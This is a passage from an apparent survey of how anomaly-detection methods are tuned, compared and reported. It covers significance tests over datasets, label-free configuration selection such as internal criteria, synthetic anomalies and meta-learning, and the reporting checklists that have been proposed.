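
A sweep on one dataset shows which detector is better on that dataset. A broader claim requires many datasets. Because some are much harder than others, the researcher should compare the detectors on each one separately. She reduces each sweep to one number per detector and dataset, such as the mean, and then tests the differences between detectors across the datasets. If she treated 50 configurations on each of 16 datasets as 800 independent comparisons, the result would look far more certain than it is, because the 50 configurations on each dataset share the same data.

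The sign test is the simplest option. It counts the datasets on which each detector wins and calculates the probability of a count at least this lopsided if each detector were equally likely to win. With 16 datasets and no ties, one detector has to win on at least 13 for significance at the 5% level.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of systems that choose and tune models automatically, uses this test instead of the more common tests on average ranks, such as the Nemenyi test that Bouman and colleagues used. The choice follows a 2016 criticism by Benavoli and colleagues that, with average ranks, the verdict on two methods can change when a third is added to the comparison or removed from it.

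The sign test ignores the size of each win, which can matter a lot. On the ten datasets of Goldstein and Uchida, kNN and LOF tie with five wins each when compared by their mean AUROCs over their values of k. But averaged over the ten datasets, kNN scores 0.845 and LOF 0.752. LOF wins by at most 0.11, while kNN wins by 0.43 on the space-shuttle data and by 0.38 on network traffic. Both summaries are valid: a user who knows nothing about her data should probably choose kNN to avoid very poor results, while one who expects anomalies that stand out only from their immediate neighbours has some reason to choose LOF.

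The choice of summary also determines what a significance test compares. One detector can be significantly better than another on mean score across the sweep but significantly worse on the expected best score from 20 configurations.

### What a sweep costs

For some detectors, a full sweep takes little longer than a single run. One run of kNN on 620,098 records of network traffic took Goldstein and Uchida 538 minutes on a single processor thread, so running k = 10 to 50 separately would take about 15 days. But finding the neighbours takes more than 99% of the time, and a list of the 50 nearest neighbours contains the 10 nearest, so one search is enough for all 41 values. By contrast, a detector that fits a robust Gaussian distribution to each of 50 clusters needed more than six days for one configuration, and most of that work must be repeated when the number of clusters changes.

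Counting trials can hide differences in training time. In the film-review experiment in *Show Your Work*, the neural network took 39 seconds to train on a GPU, while logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, so a researcher could try 25 times as many configurations of logistic regression in the same time. When Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words, they put time on the horizontal axis instead of the number of trials. The best choice was different for searches of under two hours, one day and ten days.

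The stated time may also be wrong. *Winning by Peeking* gave three systems the same nominal time limit, but it was a hard limit for only two of them. The study's own system checked the limit only before starting another round, so it could run over. Reporting the time actually used is enough to reveal such an overrun.

*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a network of researchers who study algorithm selection and tuning, says that a baseline should ideally be tuned as carefully as the new method. This can double or more than double the cost of a comparison. Stopping early to save money is risky, because a search can find strong configurations well before it shows reliably which method is better. In the policy-learning runs of *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, agreement with the final ranking rose quickly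 over the first 10 to 25 trials, but the ranking stayed sensitive to the tuning budget even after scores began to level off.

Researchers have often already done much of the computation these summaries need. Those who tried 50 random configurations before choosing one have 50 scores, and can compute a mean, a 10th percentile and a tuning curve from them without further training. Scores from manual tuning are less useful, because someone who adjusts each setting in response to the last result isn't sampling at random, so the formulas for the tuning curve don't apply.

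## Can a configuration be chosen without labelled anomalies?

A single score is a fair estimate of what a user will get if she can apply the same selection rule to her own data. She can copy a default or, if she is willing to label a hundred points, tune on those, but she can't pick the configuration with the best test AUROC. If some rule reliably found good configurations without labelled anomalies, researchers could apply it to every benchmark dataset and publish one score for each, and a sweep would matter much less.

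Several groups have proposed rules for choosing a configuration without labelled anomalies. The natural comparisons are a random choice from the same candidates, which takes no effort, and a popular detector with its usual settings, which most users would otherwise run.

### Judging a detector by its scores alone

One rule for an autoencoder is to keep the configuration that rebuilds normal data with the smallest error. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of faulty sounds inside electric cars, points out that this error is measured only on normal data, while detection depends on the gap between normal and faulty data. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) tried a version of this rule on the robust autoencoder RDA, keeping the configuration with the lowest training loss. Over 39 datasets, it did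 worst of the nine rules they compared, which included choosing at random.

Other rules, called internal criteria, check the anomaly scores for a pattern that a good detector should produce. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested seven families of these criteria in *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. They used each criterion to choose one of 297 candidates for each of 39 datasets. Each candidate was one of eight older detectors with particular settings, so each choice covered both the detector and its settings.

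One family borrows its measures from clustering. Split the n scores into a group O with the highest scores and a group I with the rest, and let c_O and c_I be the mean scores of the two groups. The Xie–Beni index is

$$\mathrm{XB}=\frac{\sum_{j\in O}(s_j-c_O)^2+\sum_{j\in I}(s_j-c_I)^2}{n\,(c_O-c_I)^2}$$

A low value means two tight groups that lie far apart, as one would hope if O contains the anomalies. But the index does not depend on which points are in O. Ma and colleagues note that a detector assigning zeros and ones at random would look good by this measure.

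Two related criteria, excess mass and mass volume, reward detectors that give most points very similar scores. IREOS also uses the data: it trains a classifier to separate each point from all the others and favours detectors that give high scores to the points that are easy to separate. IREOS took more than 16 days on the largest dataset, which has 49,534 points.

The remaining criteria compare the candidates with one another. ModelCentrality picks the candidate whose ranking of the points agrees best, on average, with the others' rankings. HITS, originally a method for ranking web pages, repeatedly updates a weight for each detector and an anomaly estimate for each point. A point's estimate rises if detectors with high weights score it highly, and a detector's weight rises if it gives high scores to points with high estimates.

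| Choice from the 297 candidates | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.342 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 |
| IREOS | 0.335 |
| Xie–Beni index | 0.354 |
| HITS | 0.397 |
| ModelCentrality, three versions | 0.395 to 0.404 |
| Always isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 |

None of the criteria that score each candidate separately was significantly better than a random choice, even though the clustering measures used the true number of anomalies. The criteria based on agreement beat random choice but only matched isolation forest, and applying them requires training all 297 candidates. Isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th best candidate on each dataset, so a better rule could improve on it considerably.

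Agreement is useful only if most of the candidates are decent. In this pool, 81 of the 297 candidates were isolation forests, the strongest detector on average, so agreeing with the majority may partly have meant resembling isolation forest. In another pool, described below, the same two criteria did worse than choosing at random.

In a review, Li and colleagues found that labels had guided the settings of eight out of ten graph detectors. In self-supervised graph detection, labels can influence the choice of training task, its settings, and the weights that combine several tasks. Li and colleagues propose using an internal criterion instead of labels, and report good results on ten self-supervised graph detectors. They also warn that "automated" tuning isn't always label-free, since PyODDS, TODS, AutoOD and AutoAD all need labelled anomalies to compare configurations.

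### Testing on artificial anomalies

A researcher who has no real anomalies can generate artificial ones and tune on those. Dai and Fan (2025) use a simple version of this for tabular data in *AutoUAD*. They train a detector on part of the normal data and hold out the rest. They then generate random points with the same mean and variance as the training data in every feature, but with no relation between the features. In data on people's heights and weights, for example, taller people tend to be heavier, but some of the generated points would be very tall and very light.

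A good detector should give the generated points higher scores than the held-out ones. Dai and Fan measure the difference by what they call the normalized pseudo discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{NPD}=\frac{\big(\operatorname{mean}(s_{\text{gen}})-\operatorname{mean}(s_{\text{held-out}})\big)^2}{2\big(\operatorname{Var}(s_{\text{gen}})+\operatorname{Var}(s_{\text{held-out}})\big)}$$

A search program then looks for the settings with the highest NPD, using earlier results to decide what to try next. These are the mean AUROCs on 38 datasets (DPAD is a newer deep detector):

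| Detector | Random settings | Default | Chosen by NPD | Best by test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.747 | 0.787 | 0.840 | 0.858 |
| Autoencoder | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.836 | 0.849 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.745 | 0.739 | 0.744 | 0.802 |
| DPAD | 0.712 | 0.737 | 0.804 | 0.834 |

The result for the one-class SVM contrasts with Soenen and colleagues' finding that tuning it on a small labelled set left it slightly worse than with its defaults. The studies used different datasets and grids, so their results aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that a small labelled set may contain only two or three anomalies, while a program can generate as many points as there are held-out normal ones, which makes the choice of configuration less noisy.

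For DeepSVDD, choosing by NPD was no better than choosing at random, although much better settings existed. A user therefore can't assume that the rule works for a detector it hasn't been tested on. Dai and Fan also acknowledge that NPD is zero for every detector if the normal data already follow a Gaussian distribution with unrelated features, because the generated points then look just like the normal data.

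Dai and Fan proposed two other criteria, which use only the scores of the training points. Neither selected settings with a significantly better AUROC than random ones for any of the four detectors, consistent with Ma and colleagues' findings. In a further test, each rule selected from a pool of up to 2,667 candidates drawn from all four detectors. NPD reached 0.835, HITS 0.734 and ModelCentrality 0.707, compared with 0.781 for isolation forest with default settings and 0.752 for a random choice.

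In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023), Fung, Qiu and colleagues make artificial image anomalies by altering normal pictures. One method, CutPaste, moves a patch within the image. The other uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to combine the content of one normal picture with the style of another. They mix the results with unaltered normal pictures and choose the detector that best separates the two groups. Ten normal pictures are enough to start with.

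The candidates were ten networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each one turns images into features and scores a new image by its distance to the three nearest normal ones. The table gives the AUROC on the hardest bird species, flower species or defect type, averaged over tasks. VisA, like MVTec AD, contains images of industrial products.

| Dataset | Largest network | Chosen with diffusion images | Chosen with CutPaste | Best by real labels |
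|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.826 |
| Flowers | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MVTec AD | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.785 |
| VisA | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.752 |

For birds, testing on the diffusion images identified the best network for 66 of 200 species, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. On MVTec AD, choosing the largest network without any test would have given better results. The networks' rankings on artificial industrial defects did not correlate to a statistically significant degree with their rankings on real ones. Fung and colleagues attribute this to real defects being subtle, such as one bent pin on a chip, with features that overlap with those of normal pictures.

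Artificial anomalies can also be too easy to detect. When Fung and colleagues used unrelated photographs as anomalies, almost every network scored close to 1.0, so the scores could not be used to pick the best one. The kind of artificial anomaly is therefore another setting that someone has to choose. A researcher who tries several kinds and keeps the one that agrees best with the test labels is again using labelled anomalies to choose the configuration.

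Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, try to make the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones. Their method, ST-SSAD, needs an unlabelled batch that includes some real anomalies, so it offers little to a user whose batch contains none yet. It alternates between training the detector and adjusting the alteration that creates the artificial anomalies, such as the size of a blanked patch. In the network's representation, the adjustment brings the centres of the normal training data and the artificial anomalies closer to the points in the unlabelled batch. Since the normal points should match already, most of the remaining distance should come from the anomalies. On 41 image tasks, ST-SSAD did significantly better than detectors with settings chosen by hand without labels.

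### Borrowing from datasets that have labels

A user without labels can still benefit from datasets that other people have labelled. Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu (2021), in *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, treat the choice like a film recommendation for a new customer who hasn't rated anything. Their system, MetaOD, starts from a table P with a row for each old dataset, a column for each of 302 candidates, and the AUPRC in each cell. It approximates the table by

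$$P_{ij}\approx U_i\cdot V_j$$

where U_i is a short list of numbers that describes dataset i and V_j is one that describes candidate j. For a new dataset, MetaOD estimates U from properties that anyone can measure without labels, such as how skewed the features are or how unbalanced the trees of an isolation forest become. It then picks the candidate with the highest predicted score, usually in under a second.

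Zhao and colleagues tested MetaOD on two collections. The first had 100 datasets in 20 families, and every test dataset had close relatives among the old ones. The second had 62 datasets with less in common. These are the mean AUPRCs:

| Method | Related datasets | Less related datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOD | 0.204 | 0.338 |
| Isolation forest | 0.154 | 0.320 |
| Candidate with the best average on old datasets | 0.152 | 0.314 |
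| Average of all 302 candidates | 0.138 | 0.269 |
| LOF | 0.128 | 0.215 |

When MetaOD could learn from closely related datasets, it almost matched the 0.205 obtained by using whichever candidate did best on those datasets. Without them, its advantage over isolation forest was not significant (p = 0.11). A hospital that has labelled last year's records may have such datasets, but a user with an entirely new kind of data does not.

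HPOD (Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) tunes a single detector and can try values that nobody has used before. It learns from old datasets to predict a configuration's AUPRC from its settings, the properties of the dataset, and internal criteria computed from the detector's scores. Criteria that are too weak to choose a configuration by themselves can still contribute to this prediction. HPOD then searches for settings with a high predicted AUPRC. When tuning LOF on a dataset of fetal heart recordings, it started with 23 neighbours and an AUPRC of 0.287. After 30 steps, it had moved to 73 neighbours and a different distance measure, with an AUPRC of 0.357. The best of 200 candidate configurations had an AUPRC of 0.361.

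Zhao and Akoglu report statistically significant average improvements of 58% over the default settings of LOF and 66% over those of isolation forest. These percentages refer to a setting's rank among the candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the default were halfway down the list, a 58% improvement would raise the rank from 0.50 to 0.79, but AUPRC might hardly change if the candidates performed similarly.

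HPOD was tested on each of 39 datasets in turn, after learning from the other 38. These are probably the 39 datasets of Ma and colleagues, since the two papers share authors, and some of those are near-duplicates. That collection lists a diabetes dataset called Pima twice, from two libraries, with the same number of points, features and anomalies. If HPOD used that collection, it would have learned from one copy before being tested on the other, which would make it look better than it would on new data.

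Searching is slow for deep detectors because a new detector must be trained for each configuration. Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2024), in *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, train one network that takes a configuration as input and outputs the weights of the corresponding detector. In tests with autoencoders on 35 datasets, their system was four times as fast as ELECT, an earlier method that also learned from old datasets.

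Dai and Fan object that methods like these aren't really unsupervised, because they depend on labels from other datasets. That is true, but it matters less for reporting, because a user can download the trained system and run it on unlabelled data, so the reported score is for a procedure she can follow. The more serious problem is that her data may not resemble those labelled datasets.

### One configuration tuned for everyone

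A simpler way to use old datasets is to find the configuration that does best on average over many of them and recommend it as a new default. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller (2025) did this for 13 detectors with more than 80 hyperparameters in total. They tuned on 498 datasets and tested on 121 others from ADBench, so no test label influenced the settings.

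They made the 498 datasets from classification data on Kaggle and kept only those on which a simple isolation forest reached an AUROC of at least 0.55. This removes hopeless tasks, but it could also remove anomalies that isolation forest misses and other detectors catch. They then searched automatically for the settings with the highest mean AUROC. Since more datasets make each trial slower, they repeated the tuning with only the 170 smallest datasets, which gave 26 tuned configurations in total.

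| Detector | Default | Tuned on 170 datasets | Tuned on 498 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.806 |
| LOF | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| CBLOF | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| Isolation forest | 0.739 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.737 | 0.785 | 0.747 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.736 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| DAGMM, a deep mixture model | 0.644 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
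| Normalizing flow | 0.612 | 0.636 | 0.638 |

Fourteen of the 26 configurations were significantly better than the defaults, and six more were better, but not significantly. Principal component analysis was the only detector that neither round of tuning improved, and Klüttermann and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation. The tests may overstate significance, because tasks drawn from the same dataset are unlikely to be independent. ADBench has 57 datasets, but ten of them, made from images and text, are split into 74 tasks, bringing the total to 121.

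Klüttermann and colleagues conclude that settings often matter more than the choice of detector. This holds for detectors with similar scores, but not across the whole table. With default settings, isolation forest and the variational autoencoder differ by 0.002, and tuning raised their scores by up to 0.020 and 0.048, respectively. However, even the tuned normalizing flow scores far below kNN with default settings, and kNN and LOF remained the top two in the paper's ranking after tuning.

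Every detector got the same computing time, about a week on a processor. The four fastest reached the limit of 10,000 trials, while the slowest were about 100 times slower and got far fewer. Like grids of unequal size, this favours the detectors with more trials, so the scores of slow deep detectors probably understate how well they could do. Equal time is a sensible rule when each user has to tune their own detector, but here the researchers tune once and everyone copies the result.

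The variational autoencoder may be an example. Its settings tuned on the smaller collection scored almost 0.04 higher than those tuned on the larger one, perhaps because faster trials allowed a longer search. Two reasonable tuning runs produced quite different recommended settings for the same detector.

Running too many trials can also lead the search to a worse configuration. For isolation forest, the search chose 356 and 230 trees, although 1,000 trees did better on the test datasets, by at most 0.001. Klüttermann and colleagues suspect that the search favoured lucky seeds. Each trial used a new seed, and small forests vary more between seeds, so among thousands of trials the highest score is more likely to come from a smaller forest with a good seed.

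The new defaults also depend on whether the training data contains anomalies. The best number of neighbours for kNN was 1, which agrees with theory for clean training data. If the training data contained anomalies, 1 would be a risky default, because even two similar anomalies could give each other low anomaly scores, like the clump of payments in the LOF example.

### Averaging the configurations

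A hyper-ensemble avoids the choice by running many configurations of a detector and averaging their anomaly scores. Suppose five configurations score a fraudulent payment at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.72, which probably still puts the payment near the top of the ranking, without anyone having to know that the fifth configuration was bad. If three of the five had failed, the average would be around 0.4 and the payment could easily be missed.

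Ding and colleagues proposed ROBOD in 2022 along with their sweep of deep detectors. It is a hyper-ensemble of autoencoders that differ in depth, width and other settings. To reduce training time, ROBOD shares weights between the networks, trains many of them at once, and uses only part of the data for each. This took 2% to 10% of the time needed to train them separately, and detection was competitive with that of other modern detectors.

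A hyper-ensemble has its own settings, mainly the number of models and the range of hyperparameter values they cover. Ma and colleagues, who share an author with the ROBOD paper, describe it as significantly more robust to these settings than ordinary detectors are to their hyperparameters. This helps with reporting, because the ensemble produces one score per dataset without selecting a configuration, and small changes to the range shouldn't change that score much.

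Zhao and Akoglu compared HPOD with a hyper-ensemble. The ensemble did reasonably well, but HPOD was significantly better for RDA and isolation forest, with p-values just under 0.05. HPOD was not significantly better for LOF. The ensemble also takes more storage and computation, because the user must keep every model and run all of them on each new point.

Averaging did much worse in the MetaOD experiments, where the average of all 302 candidates scored below isolation forest on both collections. Zhao and colleagues explain that some candidates perform poorly on any given dataset and lower the average. Their ensemble combined eight detectors, each with every setting in the grid, whereas ROBOD combines versions of one detector over a range its designers considered sensible. Averaging seems to protect against a few bad configurations, but not when bad ones are common in the grid.

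### Do pretrained detectors still need tuning?

A user who runs a released foundation model, such as OutFormer or FoMo-0D from the MacrOData comparison, has nothing to tune, so in that respect the published scores of these models are the easiest to interpret.

FoMo-0D still depends on configuration choices, but its developers made them before release. The model learned from synthetic datasets, so they had to decide what kinds of artificial anomalies to include, how large the network should be and when to stop training. If they compared several versions on a benchmark and then reported the best one on that same benchmark, they used test labels to choose the configuration.

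As in the earlier example with random detectors, this inflates scores less than picking the best version for each dataset, because a single version is used for the whole benchmark. UniOD learns from real labelled datasets, so there is a further risk that a test dataset has a near-duplicate in the training collection, as with Pima.

These models have good accuracy but don't yet clearly outperform classical methods. In MacrOData, OutFormer only narrowly outperformed EGMM, a classical ensemble whose results were averaged over a whole hyperparameter grid.

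Pretrained image detectors require the user to make more choices. Fung and colleagues compared ten networks that were already trained, and the choice between them made a large difference on the bird images. A user of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, has to choose the words. To find defective transistors, she can check whether a picture fits "a photo of a transistor" or "a photo of a transistor with defect" better, but there are many ways to phrase these descriptions.

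Fung and colleagues tried ten phrasings of the CLIP prompt on the industrial products in MVTec AD. They did not train CLIP on images of these products, but each phrasing is still a separate configuration. On the most difficult type of defect, the usual phrasing gave an AUROC of 0.741, and the best phrasing for each product gave 0.845. Averaging over the phrasings gave 0.728, and choosing a phrasing using synthetic anomalies made with CutPaste gave 0.763. Part of the 0.845 is luck, because it comes from taking the highest of ten scores for each product.

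## What reporting standards have been proposed, and what can they fix?

Readers can interpret the 0.845 for CLIP's best phrasings because Fung and colleagues reported how many phrasings they tried and how they picked the best. Reporting standards are meant to ensure that papers include such details, which many omit.

Four facts describe how researchers chose a configuration: the final values (such as a learning rate of 0.001), the range they searched (perhaps 0.0001 to 0.1), the number of configurations they tried (perhaps 50), and the selection rule (such as the highest AUROC on the test set). They can report any of these and leave out the rest.

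### What general checklists ask for

In 2019, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to fill in a checklist when they submitted a paper. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe it as part of a programme that also included a policy on sharing code and a challenge to reproduce published results. The April 2020 version, *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), has an item for reporting the "range of hyper-parameters considered", the "method to select the best hyper-parameter configuration" and a "specification of all hyper-parameters used to generate results". Another item is for reporting the "exact number of training and evaluation runs".

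Together these items cover all four facts, but the word "runs" is ambiguous. An author who tried 50 configurations and then ran the best one with five seeds could answer "five". ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, uses the same wording but lists it under results from several experiments, "such as hyperparameter search", next to the bounds for each hyperparameter. Another item is the validation performance for every test result, which authors who chose their configuration on the test set would not have. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* draws partly on a list built from *Show Your Work*, the paper that proposed tuning curves.

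NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and under the NeurIPS (2026) template, the organisers reject papers without one before review. Under the current NeurIPS guidelines, authors state whether they specified all the training details, including "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen". Unlike the 2020 list, this item does not mention the range searched or the number of trials.

Two other items partly fill the gap. Authors should state what their error bars capture, such as different data splits or different initial weights, so that readers can tell a ± over seeds from a ± over configurations. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more computation than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments". If the reported runs took 50 hours and the project took 600, readers can guess that it involved a lot of tuning, but not which method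 benefited.

Authors must complete the checklist, but they don't have to disclose the details it covers. They may answer "No" to a question if they justify the answer, and under the guidelines this is generally not grounds for rejection. The nine-page limit is a poor reason to omit full sweep results, because it doesn't apply to appendices, where a table of them would fit.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning to answer questions in their own fields, which could include a medical researcher searching a register for implausible records. Nineteen researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on the checklist and offer it to authors, referees and journals. It covers much more than tuning, and addresses failures of validity, reproducibility and generalisability in any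 science that relies on machine learning.

### Do authors comply, and does it help?

The compliance figures from NeurIPS 2019 are about code. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the remaining claims may also have been true, since a reviewer can overlook a file. A survey after the review period received 5,298 responses saying that code was available, but only 2,255 saying that the reviewer had looked at it and 1,315 saying that it had helped. A claim about tuning is harder to check than the presence of code, because the reviewer has to read the training loop.

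Papers with code also received higher scores from reviewers, but this may be because careful researchers are more likely to share code, rather than because sharing it improved the papers.

Pineau and colleagues cite better evidence from medicine, where a 2012 review found that CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, made reporting more complete on 22 items. They also cite a 2019 attempt to reproduce results from 255 machine-learning papers. It succeeded for 63.5% overall, for 85% when the original authors helped, and for 4% when they didn't reply. A gap this large suggests that papers omit a good deal of what their authors know, although authors with solid results may also have been more willing to help. More complete papers would help with that, but none of these figures measures whether the published scores would also become more accurate.

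Lu and Yan's audit of graph detectors, which compared papers with their released code, provides a small sample of how papers report selection rules. Nine of the papers cover detectors with checkpoints, and only two of those state how the authors chose the checkpoint. The LGKDE paper's description doesn't match its code, while the MUSE authors used a separate labelled validation set. Two more papers give a grid of hyperparameter values but no criterion for choosing from it. The MUSE paper appeared at NeurIPS, but a single paper can't show that the conference's checklist made the difference.

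Work can comply fully with these standards and still report a score selected on the test labels. Pineau and colleagues call work reproducible if someone can redo it with the same data and the same tools, and a score selected this way meets that definition.

### Proposals from anomaly-detection research

Lu and Yan list ten things that an evaluation of graph detectors should report. Most concern who used which labels, and when. They say researchers should name the data they used for tuning, include results for the default configuration, and state how they chose the checkpoint. Researchers who had labelled anomalies should tune on one set of graphs and report scores on another. If they used test labels for selection, they should mark the result as an upper bound.

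Some items cover choices that discussions of hyperparameters rarely mention, such as the seed and the direction of the score. Reporting the best of three seeds instead of their mean raised the final-checkpoint score by 2.57 points, about half the gain from choosing the checkpoint on test labels. Reversing the sign of a detector's scores turns an AUROC of 0.34 into 0.66. Someone who does this after seeing the result has used the test labels, even if every hyperparameter stayed the same, so authors should fix the direction in advance.

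Lu and Yan also want papers to include very simple reference methods. On the AIDS molecule dataset, a method that uses only the size and density of each graph has an AUROC of 98.7 points, so a high score there doesn't prove that a detector recognises unusual structure. To test this, Lu and Yan built anomalies with altered structure but unchanged size. They tried eight detectors on six kinds of alteration, and the AUROC was 60 points or lower in 81% of the 48 combinations. Counting small substructures gave an AUROC of at least 86. Even a complete description of a paper's tuning could fail to reveal this weakness.

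Hossain and colleagues end their audit of open-set detection with seven practices:

- Report the validation-selected score next to the test-selected one, for baselines too.
- Rerun the strongest baselines with the same seeds, splits and budget, and keep copied scores in a separate block.
- Use enough seeds for a significant result to be possible.
- Compare any tie margin used in tuning with the noise between seeds, and retest a non-default choice with more seeds.
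- Before claiming that a component helps, remove it on at least one benchmark with observed anomalies.
- Distinguish baselines that could not run from those that were merely expensive.
- Record predictions, and what would refute them, before the runs.

The advice on seeds follows from simple arithmetic. Hossain and colleagues compare detectors with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which looks at the sign and relative size of the difference for each seed. With n seeds, the smallest possible p-value is

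$$p_{\min}=2^{-(n-1)}$$

The test's smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five seeds, so a detector that wins on all five still can't reach significance at the 5% level. The minimum falls to 0.031 with six seeds and 0.002 with ten.

The researchers who give the advice on observed anomalies base it on their own detector, OUTPOST. Removing pseudo-labelling lowered OUTPOST's AUROC by 0.038 to 0.065 on the three small graphs with relabelled classes, but raised it by 0.006 on Yelp and 0.010 on T-Finance, which contain real fraud. One baseline, DEMO, was infeasible on ogbn-mag, where it needs a 2.17 TB matrix, though it ran on ogbn-arxiv, where it needs a 115 GB one.

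In their study of unstable rankings, Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets whenever computation allows, reporting results under varied configurations instead of one hand-picked configuration, and including a number such as their instability score.

The table lists what each proposal explicitly asks authors to disclose about tuning.

| Standard | Final values | Range searched | Number of trials | Selection rule |
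|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* | yes | yes | yes, as "runs" | yes |
| NeurIPS, current guidelines | yes | no | only total computation | yes |
| Lu and Yan | yes | no | no | yes, also for checkpoints |
| Hossain and colleagues | no | no | no | yes, with two rules side by side |
| Klüttermann and colleagues | no | no | no | no |

The newer proposals are more precise about test labels, but they omit two useful questions from the 2020 checklist. An author could fully follow both graph audits without disclosing that the new detector had 200 tuning trials. The questions matter less for the proposal by Klüttermann and colleagues, because a study that randomly varies configurations doesn't depend on a single choice, though it still depends on the range from which the configurations are drawn.

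### Scenarios instead of averages

Röchner and colleagues see a different problem in current benchmarks, which is that a deliberately naive detector can rank well on them. Their detector, Quantiles, scores a point by the share of its features that lie below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. On ADBench, it had the second-best average rank of five detectors, behind DTE and slightly ahead of DeepSVDD, GOAD and the one-class SVM. Yet it can't find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of the anomaly's features is extreme on its own.

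They conclude that an average over many unlike datasets is a poor measure of progress, and that researchers should instead group applications into scenarios by type of anomaly, type of data, available time and aim. In a medical register, for instance, finding errors with several different causes is more useful than finding a hundred errors with the same cause.

The Quantiles comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because every detector ran with standard hyperparameters. Some of the other detectors might outperform Quantiles with better settings, and the result would then reflect the defaults as much as ADBench.

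Scenarios could also help with choosing a configuration. Röchner and colleagues argue that if two datasets share the properties that matter, a good result on one is evidence about the other. MetaOD's results fit this idea, since it clearly beat isolation forest only when it had learned from closely related datasets.

### Where the proposals conflict

Both graph audits accept test-selected scores as extra information but not as the only result. They differ on baseline scores copied from earlier papers. Lu and Yan allow them if the source, code version, selection rule and definition of an anomaly are given, while Hossain and colleagues want the strongest baselines rerun. Rerunning takes more computation but is safer, since the published NSReg scores were too low even though their source was known.

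The right number of seeds depends on the kind of detector and on how many datasets the results are averaged over. Klüttermann and colleagues found that seeds hardly affected rankings and preferred to use the computation for more datasets. They tested classical detectors and usually averaged results over 100 datasets, so the noise from seeds largely cancelled out. The noise didn't cancel out in the same way for Hossain and colleagues, who trained neural networks on eight graphs and used ten seeds for each main comparison.

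The proposals disagree most sharply over whether to use 200 datasets or a few relevant ones, although Simon Klüttermann is an author of both papers. One way to combine them would be to collect 200 datasets for each scenario. Röchner and colleagues expect a low double-digit number of scenarios. Twelve would require 2,400 datasets, about as many as in all of MacrOData, which contains only tables. Fewer might be enough, because rankings may vary less among similar datasets, but the figure of 200 comes from a mixed collection, and nobody knows how many a single scenario would need.

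Röchner and colleagues also discuss the objection that more objectives give inventors more chances to find one on which their detector wins. Trying many configurations creates the same problem. They reply that the scenario, not the algorithm, should determine the objective, and that authors can still report the common metrics. This reply works if the community settles the scenarios first. If inventors can define a new scenario in the paper that introduces their detector, they can tune the scenario as well as the configuration.

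### Rules built into benchmarks

A benchmark can make some bad choices harder, so that less depends on what authors disclose. TSB-AD sets aside 68 time series for tuning and another 530 for the final evaluation, so researchers don't have to choose settings using the labels that produce the score. *PaAno* lists the search space for every baseline, which lets readers check how thorough the tuning was.

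But the evaluation labels are public, and authors can still learn from them while designing a method. *PaAno* uses an additional training objective for only the first 20 of 100 iterations. In its ablation table, the model with this schedule scores 53.0 points on single-variable series on the main metric, a version of AUPRC adapted to time series. It scores 47.4 if the objective stays on throughout. The full model's scores in that table match the headline results, so the ablations apparently used the evaluation series. The paper does not state whether the schedule was chosen before those runs. Its main conclusion holds either way, because even 47.4 is above the best rival's 42, but such a choice could decide the comparison for a detector that led by two points.

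Lu and Yan mention three other benchmarks with built-in rules. The organisers of MVTec AD 2, a successor to the MVTec AD collection of industrial images, keep the test labels on an evaluation server. Without those labels, a training loop can't compute the test AUROC, so it can't save the epoch with the best test score. Someone could still submit 50 versions and publish the best, unless the server limits submissions or withholds scores. Hidden labels also don't stop researchers from comparing their method with an untuned baseline.

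ADer, a benchmark for image anomaly detection, uses the same checkpoint rule for every detector. This prevents researchers from improving their results by picking the best epoch on the test set, but they can still use the test set to pick the learning rate or the number of layers. A fixed stopping point can also be unfair to detectors that learn more slowly.

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, includes validation data for choosing hyperparameters, so researchers don't need to use the test set. The results depend on how closely the validation examples resemble the test examples. If they are very similar, a detector that needs careful tuning can be tuned better on the benchmark than by a user who doesn't know what anomalies to expect.

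### What each rule would reveal about one imagined paper

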